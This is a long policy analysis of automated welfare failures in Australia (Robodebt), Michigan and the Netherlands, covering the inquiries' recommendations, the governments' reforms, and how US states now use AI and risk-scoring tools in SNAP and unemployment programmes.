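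Some lawful rules are also hard to automate because they require judgment. Allens Hub (2023), a technology law group that made a joint submission to the royal commission, argued that automated systems suit prescriptive rules best and that most government decisions need some discretion. Australia's system of penalties for jobseekers, the Targeted Compliance Framework, later ran into this problem. In April 2022, a change in the law made cancelling a person's payments discretionary instead of mandatory, but the responsible department failed to build the change into its software. According to Carney, the department took 10 months to pause the penalties after recognising the problem.

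MiDAS raises the same difficulty because fraud requires intent. A lawful version could have flagged the mismatch in wages, but an official would have had to establish what the person knew. Most flags would still have been false if fraud was rare, but an honest person who was flagged would have received a worrying letter instead of a penalty of four times the debt.

In the Netherlands, a proportional recovery rule would have removed most of the financial harm. The family in the earlier example would have owed €540 instead of €10,800, regardless of how the agency had selected them. But the software's design would still have led to discrimination, because the model would have given non-Dutch applicants higher scores and officials would have checked those parents more often.

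A government can make a bad rule lawful by changing the law, and Australia's parliament could in principle have authorised averaging. Deanna Amato would then have owed A$2,754 for benefits she had needed and received correctly at the time. Because a point of law finally ended Robodebt, Carney doubts that the old system of oversight would have ended a lawful version of it without a change of government. The Dutch case supports him, because the courts accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years and families had little basis for a challenge.

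### How far each explanation holds

On this evidence, Henman is right about the source of the false debts, because people chose the rules, and officials applying them by hand also produced wrongful debts and fraud findings. The commission is right that automation greatly increased the number of victims in Australia, because it allowed the government to send 20,000 notices a week. Automation probably also greatly increased the number of victims in Michigan. In the Netherlands, software contributed less to the debts but directly caused some of the discrimination.

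Carney's point about speed fits the two automated schemes well. Courts and tribunals work slowly, and at 20,000 notices a week, a fault that takes three months to find can affect 260,000 notices. All three cases also involved budget pressure. Michigan's agency was deep in debt, and the Dutch agencies had suffered cuts. But most public agencies are under pressure to save money, so it can't be the whole explanation.

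Some writers would object to separating the rule from the software. *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2024) treats the scheme as a socio-technical failure involving its political sponsors, its users and the people affected, as well as the system itself. InnovationAus complains that the royal commission never really tackled how technology, organisation, culture and policy interact. They have a point, because averaging attracted officials when a computer could do it cheaply, and automation attracted them because averaging let it finish a case. Imagining one without the other helps to show what each contributed, but it leaves out why officials combined them.

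### What three known failures cannot show

Governments hold inquiries after disasters, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often automation works. To estimate a failure rate, a researcher would need a list of all comparable systems, including those that ran without incident, and an error rate for each.

Shared features can mislead for the same reason. Suppose that 80 of 100 benefits agencies have savings targets, that three of the 100 suffer a disaster, and that targets make no difference to the risk. The chance that all three disasters happen at agencies with targets is:

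80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 ≈ 51%

Finding targets in all three failures would therefore be weak evidence that targets cause failure. Even if targets did cause failure, 77 of the 80 agencies with targets would not have failed.

Another weakness of the table is that its patterns come from the same cases it describes, so they should fit well. A better test would apply the eight patterns to agencies whose results were unknown beforehand and see whether agencies with more of the patterns made more errors. Three cases also can't show which pattern matters most when nearly all the patterns occur together. An agency with a lawful rule but a savings target, or with weak data but independent officials, would be more useful for separating their effects.

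The choice of cases also favours failures that people notice. People complain when they receive a demand for thousands of dollars, and enough complaints eventually lead to an inquiry. Someone wrongly denied benefits by software may never learn that they qualified, and small underpayments can continue for years, as the apportionment errors did. Wrongful denials may be more common than Robodebt-style debts, but the three inquiries could not establish this because they were investigating other problems.

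The opposite possibility, that automation often does good, has some support. Elea Wurth, a consultant who examined the data matching for the royal commission, told it that automation could make services more accurate as well as cheaper. The commission accepted that automation and AI could produce effective services "when done well", according to iTnews, but warned that more sophisticated systems could fail faster, on a larger scale and in ways that are harder to trace. Both are judgments about what could happen, and neither includes a count of successes or failures.

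The three cases are much more useful for disproving general claims. Robodebt shows that a right of appeal is not enough to stop an unlawful scheme, since people appealed and won, yet the scheme ran for more than two further years. The Dutch case shows that having a human decision-maker is not enough either.

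## What the inquiries recommended and what governments did

The royal commission on Robodebt made 57 recommendations. Most concern lawyers, cabinet papers, tribunals and the public service, and only two deal specifically with automated decision-making. This fits the commission's account of the scheme, in which officials chose an unlawful rule and software applied it quickly.

### The Australian recommendations

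The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made these recommendations that bear on automated schemes:

| Number | What it asks for | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 15.1 to 15.3 | Every new policy proposal states whether it needs a change in the law. Any legal advice on that point goes to ministers with it, plus a statement of whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law practice, has reviewed the advice and agrees | Officials assured cabinet that no legislation was needed and left out averaging |
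| 13.1 and 13.2 | Services Australia consults frontline staff when designing programmes, and managers respond to their feedback | Staff objected early, without effect |
| 17.1 | The government considers a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts | Claimants and their lawyers could not find out how the system worked |
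| 17.2 | The government considers giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness, bias and ease of use | The Ombudsman's inquiry did not expose the illegality |
| 18.1 | Staff do not start or continue recovery while a person disputes a debt, unless a law expressly allows it | The department took money before anyone had properly reviewed the debt |
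| 20.1 to 20.4 | Agencies report important tribunal rulings to their senior officials and train their lawyers to give rulings due regard. The tribunal publishes the important ones | The department lost repeatedly, did not appeal and carried on |

Recommendation 15.1 separates the lawfulness of a scheme from parliament's approval of its spending. A scheme can have a lawful budget and still apply an unlawful rule. Recommendations 15.2 and 15.3 apply only when somebody has given legal advice, so a department that avoids asking for advice would still have to make the statement required by 15.1, but no outside lawyer would have to check it.

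Under recommendations 15.5 and 15.6, officials would document the assumptions behind projected savings and give them to the finance department to test. Doing so in 2015 could have exposed the assumption that a mismatch in the records usually meant an overpayment.

Recommendation 17.1 is worded more weakly than it first looks. It recommends only that the government "consider" legislation. The information it recommends would be on departmental websites, so a person who receives a debt letter would still have to look for it. It also doesn't require an official to make the final decision, although Carney notes that the commission thought human judgment vital in social security and favoured a human decision-maker at the end of some processes.

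### Why the government counted 56

The commission's last recommendation, the only one of its 57 without a number, was to repeal section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts cabinet documents from release. The government would then need an identifiable public interest reason to keep a document secret, and calling it a cabinet document would no longer be enough.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) called this a "closing observation" and rejected it. The government could then announce that it had accepted all 56 recommendations, fully or in principle.

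The government argued that ministers need to disagree freely in private before they defend a decision together in public, and that secrecy encourages frank advice. This is a good reason to protect a record of who argued for what, but a much weaker reason to hide a description of how a scheme calculates people's debts. Carney points out that if the workings of a future scheme appeared only in cabinet documents, the public still could not get them.

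### The government's replies

Accepting a recommendation "in principle" meant that the government supported its aim but preferred another method or wanted to consider it further. The government accepted recommendation 15.2 in principle, arguing that short summaries of legal problems would be more useful to ministers than complete legal advice. This may be true, but a misleading summary was part of the problem in 2015. The statement from the Australian Government Solicitor under recommendation 15.3, which the government accepted in full, is therefore an important check on what the summary leaves out.

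The government also fully accepted recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, but this committed it to little because they were only to consider acting. Elsewhere in the response it went further and promised to develop a legal framework for automated decisions. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported at the time that the government was still considering both the framework and the auditing body. The Australian Government's *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* announced funding to develop the framework.

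In its reply to recommendation 17.1, the Australian government mentioned review rights and enough transparency for "independent scrutiny", but not the access to business rules and algorithms that the commission had called for. In its reply to recommendation 18.1, it promised fair and respectful debt recovery but did not specifically promise to pause recovery during a dispute.

Less than a year after the response, the Australian Government's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* counted 28 recommendations as fully implemented. According to the government's *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*, Services Australia reported that it had implemented 25 of the 26 recommendations it was leading. The remaining one concerned the governance of data matching with the tax office. An independent body was still checking 11 of those 25.

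These counts show that agencies completed the actions they had planned. As BTW Media observes, a recommendation marked as implemented meets the government's own definition of "implemented", which doesn't prove that the new control will detect the next unlawful rule.

For example, Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* reports criticism from the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare advocacy group, that recovery still continues by default while a debt is under review, although the person can ask for a pause. That puts the burden on people who may not know they can ask, or who are not opening the agency's letters.

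Better wage data may help more people than any of these procedures. Most employers now report wages through Single Touch Payroll, which lets Services Australia fill in much of a recipient's income report in advance. The government expects this to prevent many overpayments. It also gives officials less reason to estimate fortnightly earnings from an annual total, though they still have to apply the law correctly.

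### The new tribunal and council

The largest completed reform is the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the tribunal whose rulings the department had ignored. The new tribunal charges no fee for social security cases.

According to Carney, the government lost about 210 Robodebt cases at the first level of the old tribunal and did not appeal any of them. Those hearings and rulings were private. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and a public ruling, which the department might have had to apply to everyone. Because the department accepted each loss, each ruling affected only one debt.

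The law that created the new tribunal in 2024 makes this tactic harder to use. The tribunal can now publish important social security rulings with the names removed. Its president can send a case that raises a significant issue to a panel of senior members, and most other members must take the panel's rulings into account. The president must also tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that appear in the tribunal's cases.

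The president can also report such problems to the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that the new law revived after it lost its funding under an earlier government. The council can investigate systemic problems itself. After a referral from the tribunal, the agency concerned has three months to report to the council on what it has done.

By the end of July 2025, the tribunal had published 104 social security decisions. It finalised 4,358 social security cases between mid-October 2024 and the end of June 2025, so it published roughly one in 40. This low share is not necessarily a failure, because the commission asked only for rulings of wider importance to be published. But outsiders have to trust the tribunal to identify those rulings, and second-level social security hearings are no longer public.

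The first referral to the council concerned apportionment errors in Australia's benefits computer systems. A panel of the old tribunal ruled on the issue in 2024, and officials soon paused recovery of the affected debts. The new tribunal's president made the referral that December, and in March 2025 the council decided not to hold an inquiry.

The courts later disagreed with parts of the panel's ruling, and parliament settled the matter with a retrospective law and a compensation scheme. The referral system worked in that one case brought a widespread error to senior officials' attention. The case doesn't show whether the council would press a government that refused to act, because officials had already paused recovery and the courts were considering the law.

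In 2025 Parliament also required agency heads and their staff to help with the Ombudsman's investigations, and gave the Ombudsman wider access to agency records. These changes directly address the way officials misled the Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry. But Carney notes that the Ombudsman already had strong powers then, did not use them, and left doubts about the scheme's legality out of published reports. The new powers would be of limited use if the office is still reluctant to confront the government.

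### The missing framework and regulator

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions by federal agencies. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) describes a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Officials spoke with 46 organisations and received more than 40 formal submissions. There was then little public sign of the work until July 2026, when the Australian Government again promised to develop a framework in its *AI Consumer safety priorities*. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar, notes that the royal commission had recommended such a framework three years earlier.

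Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 to carry out recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. She told parliament that the government had accepted both and implemented neither, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. According to a machine-written summary on OPAX's page *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, the bill would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep humans accountable, and would generally prevent agencies from automating decisions that require discretion. The page lists the bill's introduction and second reading, both on 7 September, and no later stage.

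The 2024 consultation exposed a disagreement about how much agencies should reveal. The Attorney-General's Department asked how to balance transparency against protecting sensitive information about business processes and systems. Agencies have some reason to worry, since publishing the exact threshold for a fraud check would let people stay just below it.

Carney thinks there should be no balancing in social security, because the commission deliberately stated the demand without exceptions. He would apply the demand to private suppliers too. If no company will sell software on those terms, he thinks the government should build its own, even if that costs more. It should negotiate access to existing systems within a reasonable time or replace them.

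His main example is the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, a statistical model that sorts unemployed people into different levels of employment support. Its formula is secret, and the government publishes no figures on how often it is wrong. The result can determine how much help people get and what they must do to keep their benefit, but it doesn't count as a decision they can take to the tribunal. In May 2026 the government said it would replace the model.

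From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act requires organisations to disclose certain uses of computer programs in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a program uses personal information to make a decision likely to significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something closely connected with such a decision. Carney objects that organisations must disclose that they use a program but not how it works. Under such a rule, Robodebt's privacy policy could have mentioned automated debt decisions without explaining averaging.

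Federal agencies must also publish statements about their use of AI. Carney cites research by Kimberlee Weatherall and colleagues that found patchy compliance. Services Australia's statement, published in February 2025, lists the kinds of work it may automate and promises a "human in the loop" where appropriate, which leaves the agency to decide when that is. New provisions for Australia's disability support scheme are more specific and require letters to participants to say when a computer program made the decision.

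Nobody yet does the auditing job described in 17.2. Australia set up an AI Safety Institute in 2026 to test advanced models and advise ministers, agencies and regulators, but the Australian Government (2026) stated in its response to a Senate inquiry that the institute "will not be a regulator". The government prefers to rely on existing laws, including privacy and administrative law, and adapt them where necessary. Existing administrative law stopped Robodebt, but only after more than four years.

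### A later failure in the jobseeker penalty system

An agency can easily repeat some of these mistakes. In 2022, Australia's parliament passed a law that made cancelling jobseekers' payments discretionary, but the Targeted Compliance Framework's software kept cancelling them automatically. The law also required a "digital protection framework", which the department responsible failed to introduce for more than three years.

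The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the failure in August 2025. Carney finds many of Robodebt's weaknesses in that report. Policy staff dominated a weak legal branch, the department consulted too little and kept poor records, and its quality checks did not catch the problem promptly. The tribunal did not detect or refer the problem.

The unlawful cancellations began more than a year before the royal commission reported, so they don't prove that its recommendations failed. But they continued after Robodebt had become the best-known failure in Australian public administration, which is more worrying.

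In December 2025, the department promised that public servants would always be involved in penalty decisions. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that some of the most severe penalties would resume in late October 2026, more than two years after the department began suspending them. The department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Welfare advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unfair and unlawful decisions. An independent auditor of the kind proposed in 17.2 could have tested the repaired system before the penalties resumed.

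### Carney's stress test

In a 2026 article, Carney asks whether the reformed Australian system would stop another harmful scheme. He considers two imaginary schemes. One has all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. The other uses advanced machine learning or a large language model and promises results just as attractive to politicians.

He first asks whether people would know that software had harmed them. By early 2017, some Robodebt claimants knew that a crude form of automation was involved, but the details of the method remained secret. Under the new rules, an agency could still keep the workings of a future scheme secret. A freedom of information request might confirm that the agency used automation, but only if somebody suspected it and asked.

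A person who did find out would have better access to an individual remedy than before, and Carney is fairly positive about this. But very few Robodebt debts reached the old tribunal, and some of the reasons remain. People must first go through an internal review. The department allows itself 49 days for this and sometimes takes much longer. Before the review, the agency offers an explanation from a subject-matter expert, which people may mistake for another compulsory step.

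The legal meaning of "decision" is also an obstacle, because a person can normally take only a final decision to the tribunal, and during Robodebt the department sometimes delayed making one or refused to. The 2024 consultation paper noted that the definition might be too narrow, but the government has not yet settled on a wider one.

Carney would extend it to software that determines what support a person receives, but not to software that selects people for a fraud investigation. He reasons that selection does no more harm than an investigator's choice of which file to open first. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because in the Dutch case new applications selected by the risk-scoring model were not paid until an official had finished checking them. Carney does want a regulator to examine such models for bias, but that would help future applicants more than those already waiting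 for their money.

The next part of the test is whether one person's victory would help everybody else. The new tribunal is most clearly an improvement here, because its president can refer a systemic problem after a single case, but somebody has to notice the problem first. Robodebt cases made up only about 1% of the old tribunal's first-level social security caseload, and the department had not labelled them. To count them later, the royal commission's staff had to search files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. Requiring agencies to label every case that involves automation would take little work and make such patterns easier to see.

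Even if the tribunal finds the problem, the government may not fix it. The three-month deadline requires an agency to report what it has done, not to correct the error. Carney contrasts Australia's pause on apportionment debts with Britain's handling of Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit. The Universal Credit software caused large swings in some people's payments when paydays fell awkwardly. After adverse findings, the government declined to rebuild the system because of the cost.

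Carney concludes that individuals now have better protection but the reforms do little to prevent harm to large groups. A rough calculation supports him. At Robodebt's rate of 20,000 notices a week, a new scheme would send about 400,000 during a seven-week internal review and the three months the agency is allowed for responding to a referral. That excludes the wait for the tribunal's hearing and ruling.

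The low appeal rate supports his argument less than it did under the old system, because the tribunal now needs only one good case to warn of a problem, and a scheme of that size would probably produce many. The delay is harder to fix, because reviewing even one case carefully takes time.

Carney also doubts that agencies would prevent the harm at the design stage. Savings measures usually emerge from secret budget negotiations, so consultation tends to begin after the government has announced the policy and counted the savings. Services Australia has promised to design services with the people who use them, but he expects that this will often only approve decisions already made. He suggests that agencies at least launch such schemes as trials and accept that changes may reduce the savings. The finance department would have to agree to this in advance.

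Priergaard's earlier study of Robodebt's origins supports this concern. Carney quotes Priergaard's complaint that the commission's recommendations don't deal with the pressure on departments to find savings. The complaint is slightly unfair, because the commission recommended a full review of the structure of the social services portfolio and of Services Australia's place in it. A better structure might reduce the pressure to save money through debt recovery, but governments would still want savings.

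Carney favours a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints. He considers a proposal by the legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng the most promising model. Their regulator would review individual cases and continually monitor whether systems were working as intended. He also opposes rules that apply stronger safeguards only to "high-risk" systems. The apportionment errors looked trivial in any single fortnight, so an agency could have classed the software as low risk.

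A thought experiment can't show how likely another Robodebt is, and Carney describes the new powers as promising but untested. A future minister or tribunal president might act much faster than the law requires. The Australian government took a similar view to Carney's on one point in its 2023 response, when it agreed with Holmes that the recommendations alone could not prevent a repeat, because the culture of the public service depends on the government of the day. This is a good argument for an independent regulator, which the July 2026 promise of a framework doesn't mention. Such a regulator could keep working under a government that had lost interest in reform.

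### The Netherlands

The Dutch parliamentary inquiry of 2024 held all three branches of the state responsible, so a new law on automation would only partly solve the problems it described. Preventing a repeat requires milder laws and judges who protect individuals, as well as control over risk-scoring models.

Some of the most important changes came before the inquiry reported. After the highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule, parliament added a hardship clause to the law on allowances in 2020, 16 years after the Council of State had recommended one. The clause lets officials depart from the rules when applying them would be seriously unfair.

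The Netherlands has also gone further than Australia towards the openness and oversight described in 17.1 and 17.2. The government opened a public register of the algorithms its agencies use in December 2022, and the data protection authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms since January 2023. A register helps outsiders only if agencies enter their systems and describe them accurately. This is a serious limitation because the tax administration had wrongly told the same authority that it did not use nationality to select people for checks.

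Carney cites Maarten Bouwmeester, who has studied how parliament and the courts failed to control the Dutch scheme. In his broader work on welfare automation, Bouwmeester finds that political pressure for strict conditions often overwhelms safeguards, and that people struggle to challenge decisions because the rules are complicated and legal aid is scarce.

### Michigan

Michigan held no inquiry comparable to the Australian or Dutch ones, so it has no single list of recommendations. The lessons from MiDAS come from the Auditor General's reports, the lawsuits, changes in state law and guidance from the US Department of Labor.

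The US Department of Labor issued guidance to all states in October 2015 on people's rights when states look for and recover overpayments. One of its officials had warned Michigan about automated fraud findings a month earlier. Under the guidance, a state had to verify the result of a computer match independently before acting on it, and give the person notice and a chance to respond. These requirements addressed two of MiDAS's worst faults.

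The 2017 settlement of *Zynda v. Arwood* produced the most concrete changes. Michigan promised, among other things, to wait for the outcome of an appeal before collecting, which is roughly what recommendation 18.1 proposed in Australia six years later.

Michigan's law requiring a person to verify fraud findings would have stopped the fully automated ones. It is a weak safeguard by itself, because the agency also had to reverse many older findings that involved an investigator.

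Michigan held no inquiry, which limited what it could learn. The lawsuits exposed how the agency and its suppliers designed the system, but the judges were deciding particular legal claims and had no reason to examine how the state plans and buys software in general. The court-approved settlements also ended claims against the state without a trial. However, the Michigan Supreme Court's 2022 ruling on damages gives agencies a financial reason to be careful, which many of the Australian recommendations do not.

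## Language models already at work in benefits agencies

Michigan's health department now uses AI to check food assistance cases before it approves them. The department, which is separate from the agency that ran MiDAS, says its staff still make every decision. Several other states have bought risk-scoring models for the same purpose or plan to buy AI tools. A 2025 federal budget law gives nearly all of them a strong financial reason to do so.

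### Michigan's case reader

David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, described the tool to a state Senate subcommittee in March 2026. The tool helps staff review a SNAP case line by line and check the decision before any money goes out. Knezek said the department had reviewed 17,500 cases this way in three months, far more than staff could manage by hand.

Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the tool found more than $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 case reads, which works out to about $100 a case. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* links the same sum to all 17,500 reviews, which would make it less than $9 a case. Blake also reports that officials have not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly. Without that figure, nobody outside the department can tell how much of the $150,000 came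 from actual errors.

The tool, MiCARA, combines AI with rule-based indicators. A department spokesperson confirmed in States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) that it runs on Vertex AI, a Google platform for building generative AI and other machine learning models. MiCARA probably uses a language model, since reading a case line by line is typical work for one, but the spokesperson named only the platform. For several years the department has also used optical character recognition, an older technology that turns a scanned payslip into text and figures but doesn't assess the case.

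The department's statement that staff remain responsible for decisions doesn't explain what they do with a flag. In the Dutch scandal, officials could open a parent's file but could not see why the model had selected it. On 30 July, the ACLU of Michigan sent a letter and records request, *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), asking whether Michigan's staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. It also requested test results, examples of fabricated output, and error rates for applicants with limited English or incomplete documents.

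The department tells applicants that it may verify their information through "data matching and review processes". An applicant who read this would not learn that AI had examined their case.

Knezek also told the senators that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud", moments after describing them as the cases most likely to contain a payment error. Most payment errors are innocent mistakes by claimants or caseworkers. MiDAS did its worst damage by treating a mismatch in the records as fraud, so a senior official in the same state should be careful to distinguish errors from fraud.

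### Federal approval

States need federal permission for some of these tools. Under the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), states only have to notify the agency, which oversees SNAP, about familiar tools such as character recognition, chatbots for general enquiries and bots that follow fixed rules. They must get its approval before using AI or any other technology outside this group.

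To get approval, a state must explain how the tool will affect access to the programme and the work of its civil servants. It must also describe how it will monitor accuracy and how it will audit the tool's individual actions when somebody appeals. These requirements are sensible and would create a written record. MiCARA appears to need approval, but there is no public information on whether Michigan applied for it. The ACLU of Michigan also requested records of any application.

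### The cost-sharing rule

The federal government has until now paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the new rule, a state pays 5% of benefit costs if its payment error rate is between 6% and 8%, 10% if it is between 8% and 10%, and 15% if it is higher. States can use either their 2025 or 2026 rate for the first year, according to ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). Missouri, with an error rate of 8.7% and about $1.5 billion in annual benefits, could owe $150 million.

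Michigan's SNAP payment error rate was 9.89% in fiscal 2025. *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026) puts the possible cost to the state at $300 million. If that is the 10% share, getting the rate just below 8% would save about $150 million a year, four times what Michigan is spending to lower it.

Because the scale has steps, a state that lowers its rate from 8.1% to 7.9% halves its bill, while one that goes from 9.9% to 8.1% saves nothing. States with a 2025 rate of at least 13.34% do not have to start paying until at least fiscal 2029, so in the short run a state at 14% is better off than one at 13%.

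The law also makes staff more expensive for states. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025) explains that the federal share of administrative costs falls from 50% to 25% from fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. If employing a caseworker costs $80,000 a year, the state's share rises from $40,000 to $60,000.

SAS, which sells a risk-scoring product for SNAP, quotes one of its employees as saying that such tools have gone from a "nice-to-have" to a "must-have". He had spent three months visiting dozens of states to discuss their budgets.

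Reviewers calculate the payment error rate from a monthly sample of households receiving SNAP, as the State of Michigan explains, so wrongful denials do not affect what a state owes. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service reports that the separate case and procedural error rate rose from 23% in fiscal 2016 to 45% in fiscal 2023. Its *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* lists rates of 49.83% for Michigan and 54.99% for Florida.

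### How an accurate tool can raise wrongful denials

Suppose a state is about to approve 1,000 applications for the same monthly amount, but 100 of the households do not qualify. The payment error rate would be 10%. A tool reads every case and flags 90 of the 100 ineligible households and 45 of the 900 eligible ones, so it classifies 94.5% of the cases correctly.

Caseworkers then ask the 135 flagged households for more documents. Suppose all 90 ineligible households drop out, and a third of the 45 eligible ones fail to send the right papers in time. The state now pays 895 households, of which 10 do not qualify:

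10 ÷ 895 ≈ 1.1%

The state has cut its error rate from 10% to 1.1% and owes nothing towards benefits. But 15 eligible households get no food assistance, and the error rate does not include them. The assumption that a third would fail to respond is fairly conservative, since officials in the Dutch sample of childcare cases did not get a full reply to about half of their requests for documents.

Now suppose the state sets the tool to flag more households, so that it flags 95 of the ineligible ones and 180 of the eligible ones. If a third of those 180 fail to respond, the state pays 845 households, including 5 that do not qualify. The official error rate falls further, to 0.6%, so a manager who saw only that rate would prefer the second setting, even though wrongful denials rise from 15 to 60.

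The same thing can happen without any tool, because turning away a group of applicants lowers the rate whenever the group's own error rate is higher than the state's. Say a state pays $100 million a year, of which $10.5 million is in error. One group, perhaps people with irregular earnings, receives $10 million of the total, with $2 million in error. If the state stopped paying the whole group, its rate would be:

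($10.5m − $2m) ÷ ($100m − $10m) ≈ 9.4%

That takes the state below 10%, so its share of benefit costs drops from $15 million to $9 million. The group loses $8 million it was entitled to.

An agency cannot lawfully refuse a whole group like this, but it can ask the group for more proof and close the cases of those who don't answer. The cost-sharing rule rewards strictness in doubtful cases, which tend to involve people with complicated lives. It doesn't reward refusing a household that the state would certainly have paid correctly, because that reduces total spending without removing an error and so slightly raises the error rate.

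States could put the same software to better use. They have some reason to look for underpayments, since these count towards the rate. They could also run the tool on denials before sending them out, though they would gain nothing under the cost-sharing rule and might lose a little if the extra households they approved had complicated cases.

Large numbers of people can lose benefits without AI. ProPublica reports that more than 400,000 people in Arizona, nearly 47% of the state's participants, lost SNAP after July 2025 as an underfunded agency applied a new law. Florida had the next largest decline, at below 16%. The law tightened eligibility, so many of these people may no longer have qualified. But the gap between the two states suggests that how an agency runs the programme matters a great deal.

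### What other agencies use

New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini, a language model, to simplify how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. Other states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Officials still make the decisions, but wrong information from these tools can cost people money. Ho and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that wrongly told landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

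Nevada has spent about $1 million on the SAS product, which scores possible errors in the state's SNAP cases by risk so that staff can start with the highest. According to Blake, SAS reported that the product helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. Nevada says the system has caused no wrongful denials or delays. Confirming this would require reviewing the denied cases. West Virginia bought the same product for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully running by early 2027.

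Florida's plan is at an earlier stage. Garcia reports in *Florida may hire an AI vendor to help decide which hungry families* that Republican leaders added $4 million for an AI contract to the state budget just before completing it. Seven members of Congress wrote to the state in August 2026 to object that the technology was "relatively unproven".

The software with the most power over SNAP cases is older and simpler than language models. In Texas, a bot compares case records with death records. If it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case, which triggers a notice of adverse action. In Illinois and New Mexico, bots process routine reports on their own when a household reports no changes, and pass the rest to an official. None of these bots needs a language model, because their tasks have fixed answers.

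Kansas has gone further. Its new unemployment insurance system handles some "auto-adjudication", leaving workers with the cases that need judgment, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). PYMNTS does not specify whether a language model makes any of these decisions, and a rules engine could make them for simple claims.

The table lists these systems roughly from least to most delegation.

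| Place | What the software does | Type | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Helps people submit information for an unemployment claim | Language model | In development |
| Michigan | Flags possible errors before staff approve a SNAP case | Probably a language model, plus rules | Running |
| New York City | Flags mismatched calculations before a worker processes a SNAP case, according to ArcaMax | AI of an unspecified type | Running |
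| Nevada | Scores SNAP cases for staff to review | Risk-scoring model | Running |
| West Virginia | Scores SNAP cases for staff to review | Risk-scoring model | Partly in place |
| Florida | Would look for errors in SNAP cases | Machine learning | Funded |
| Kansas | Decides some unemployment issues | Unspecified | Running |
| Texas | Triggers notices to one-person SNAP households reported dead | Rule-based bot | Running in 2025 |

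Brazil's social security institute uses AI to detect fake medical certificates in claims for temporary disability benefit. It introduced the tool after people began using AI to make fake certificates, according to *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026).

No state in the table is known to let a language model decide a SNAP case, partly because a federal rule reserves those decisions for merit staff. That rule may loosen. In *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), the USDA Food and Nutrition Service invited states to propose trials in which other staff certify cases. The invitation covers only human staff, but it shows that the agency is willing to reconsider who may decide.

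### The case for deployment

Supporters of using language models in benefits agencies first point to how badly the present system works. During the pandemic, state unemployment agencies received up to 33 times the usual number of claims. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42%. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants waited over a month for their money.

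Ho and colleagues use these figures to argue that critics of automation often ignore what agencies face. Staff cannot handle such caseloads on paper, and a late payment can harm someone with rent due as much as a wrong payment can. Human decisions are also inconsistent, as the "benefits roulette" in unemployment claims shows. They think well-designed AI could cut waits from months to days and help more eligible people claim.

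The high human error rate is a strong argument against leaving things as they are, but a weaker one for any particular tool, because it doesn't show that software would make fewer mistakes. Ho and colleagues accept this and want agencies to measure whether people or machines are more likely to wrongly deprive someone of a benefit. They are wary of one state's claim that its AI had taught itself all the eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month.

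Kansas has had more concrete success. Its old unemployment system dated from the 1970s and was available only 65% of the time. About 90% of people seeking help can now get it online, and training a new employee takes two weeks instead of eight. But the state replaced the whole system, so most of the improvement may have come from having reliable computers.

### The critics' case

Lawyers who represent claimants mostly object to the lack of testing and explanation. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents people on public benefits, told States Newsroom that agencies too often introduce AI without adequate tests and turn recipients into "guinea pigs". Human review is of little use if nobody can explain the software's result. Gilman thinks such review is essential but wants reviewers to understand the software's limits so that they don't simply defer to it.

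Kevin De Liban, the founder of TechTonic Justice, successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set how many hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid. Thousands of people lost hours. De Liban told Axios that for more than a year and a half after the state began using the algorithm, nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked, and he eventually worked it out himself.

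Jennifer Lord, who represented people falsely accused by MiDAS, worries that private companies are in effect writing the rules while their government customers ask them to save as much money as possible. She adds that people who need benefits have the least access to lawyers, and some have no computer. An error that a well-off person would get corrected in a week can therefore go unchallenged.

Most of this experience comes from formulas and rules engines, so it doesn't prove that language models will fail in the same way. It is better evidence about the agencies, which bought systems they could not explain and left claimants to find the faults. The secrecy over MiCARA's false flags suggests that agencies have not changed much. De Liban's success also depended on an algorithm that one lawyer could reconstruct, and a language model would be much harder to reconstruct.

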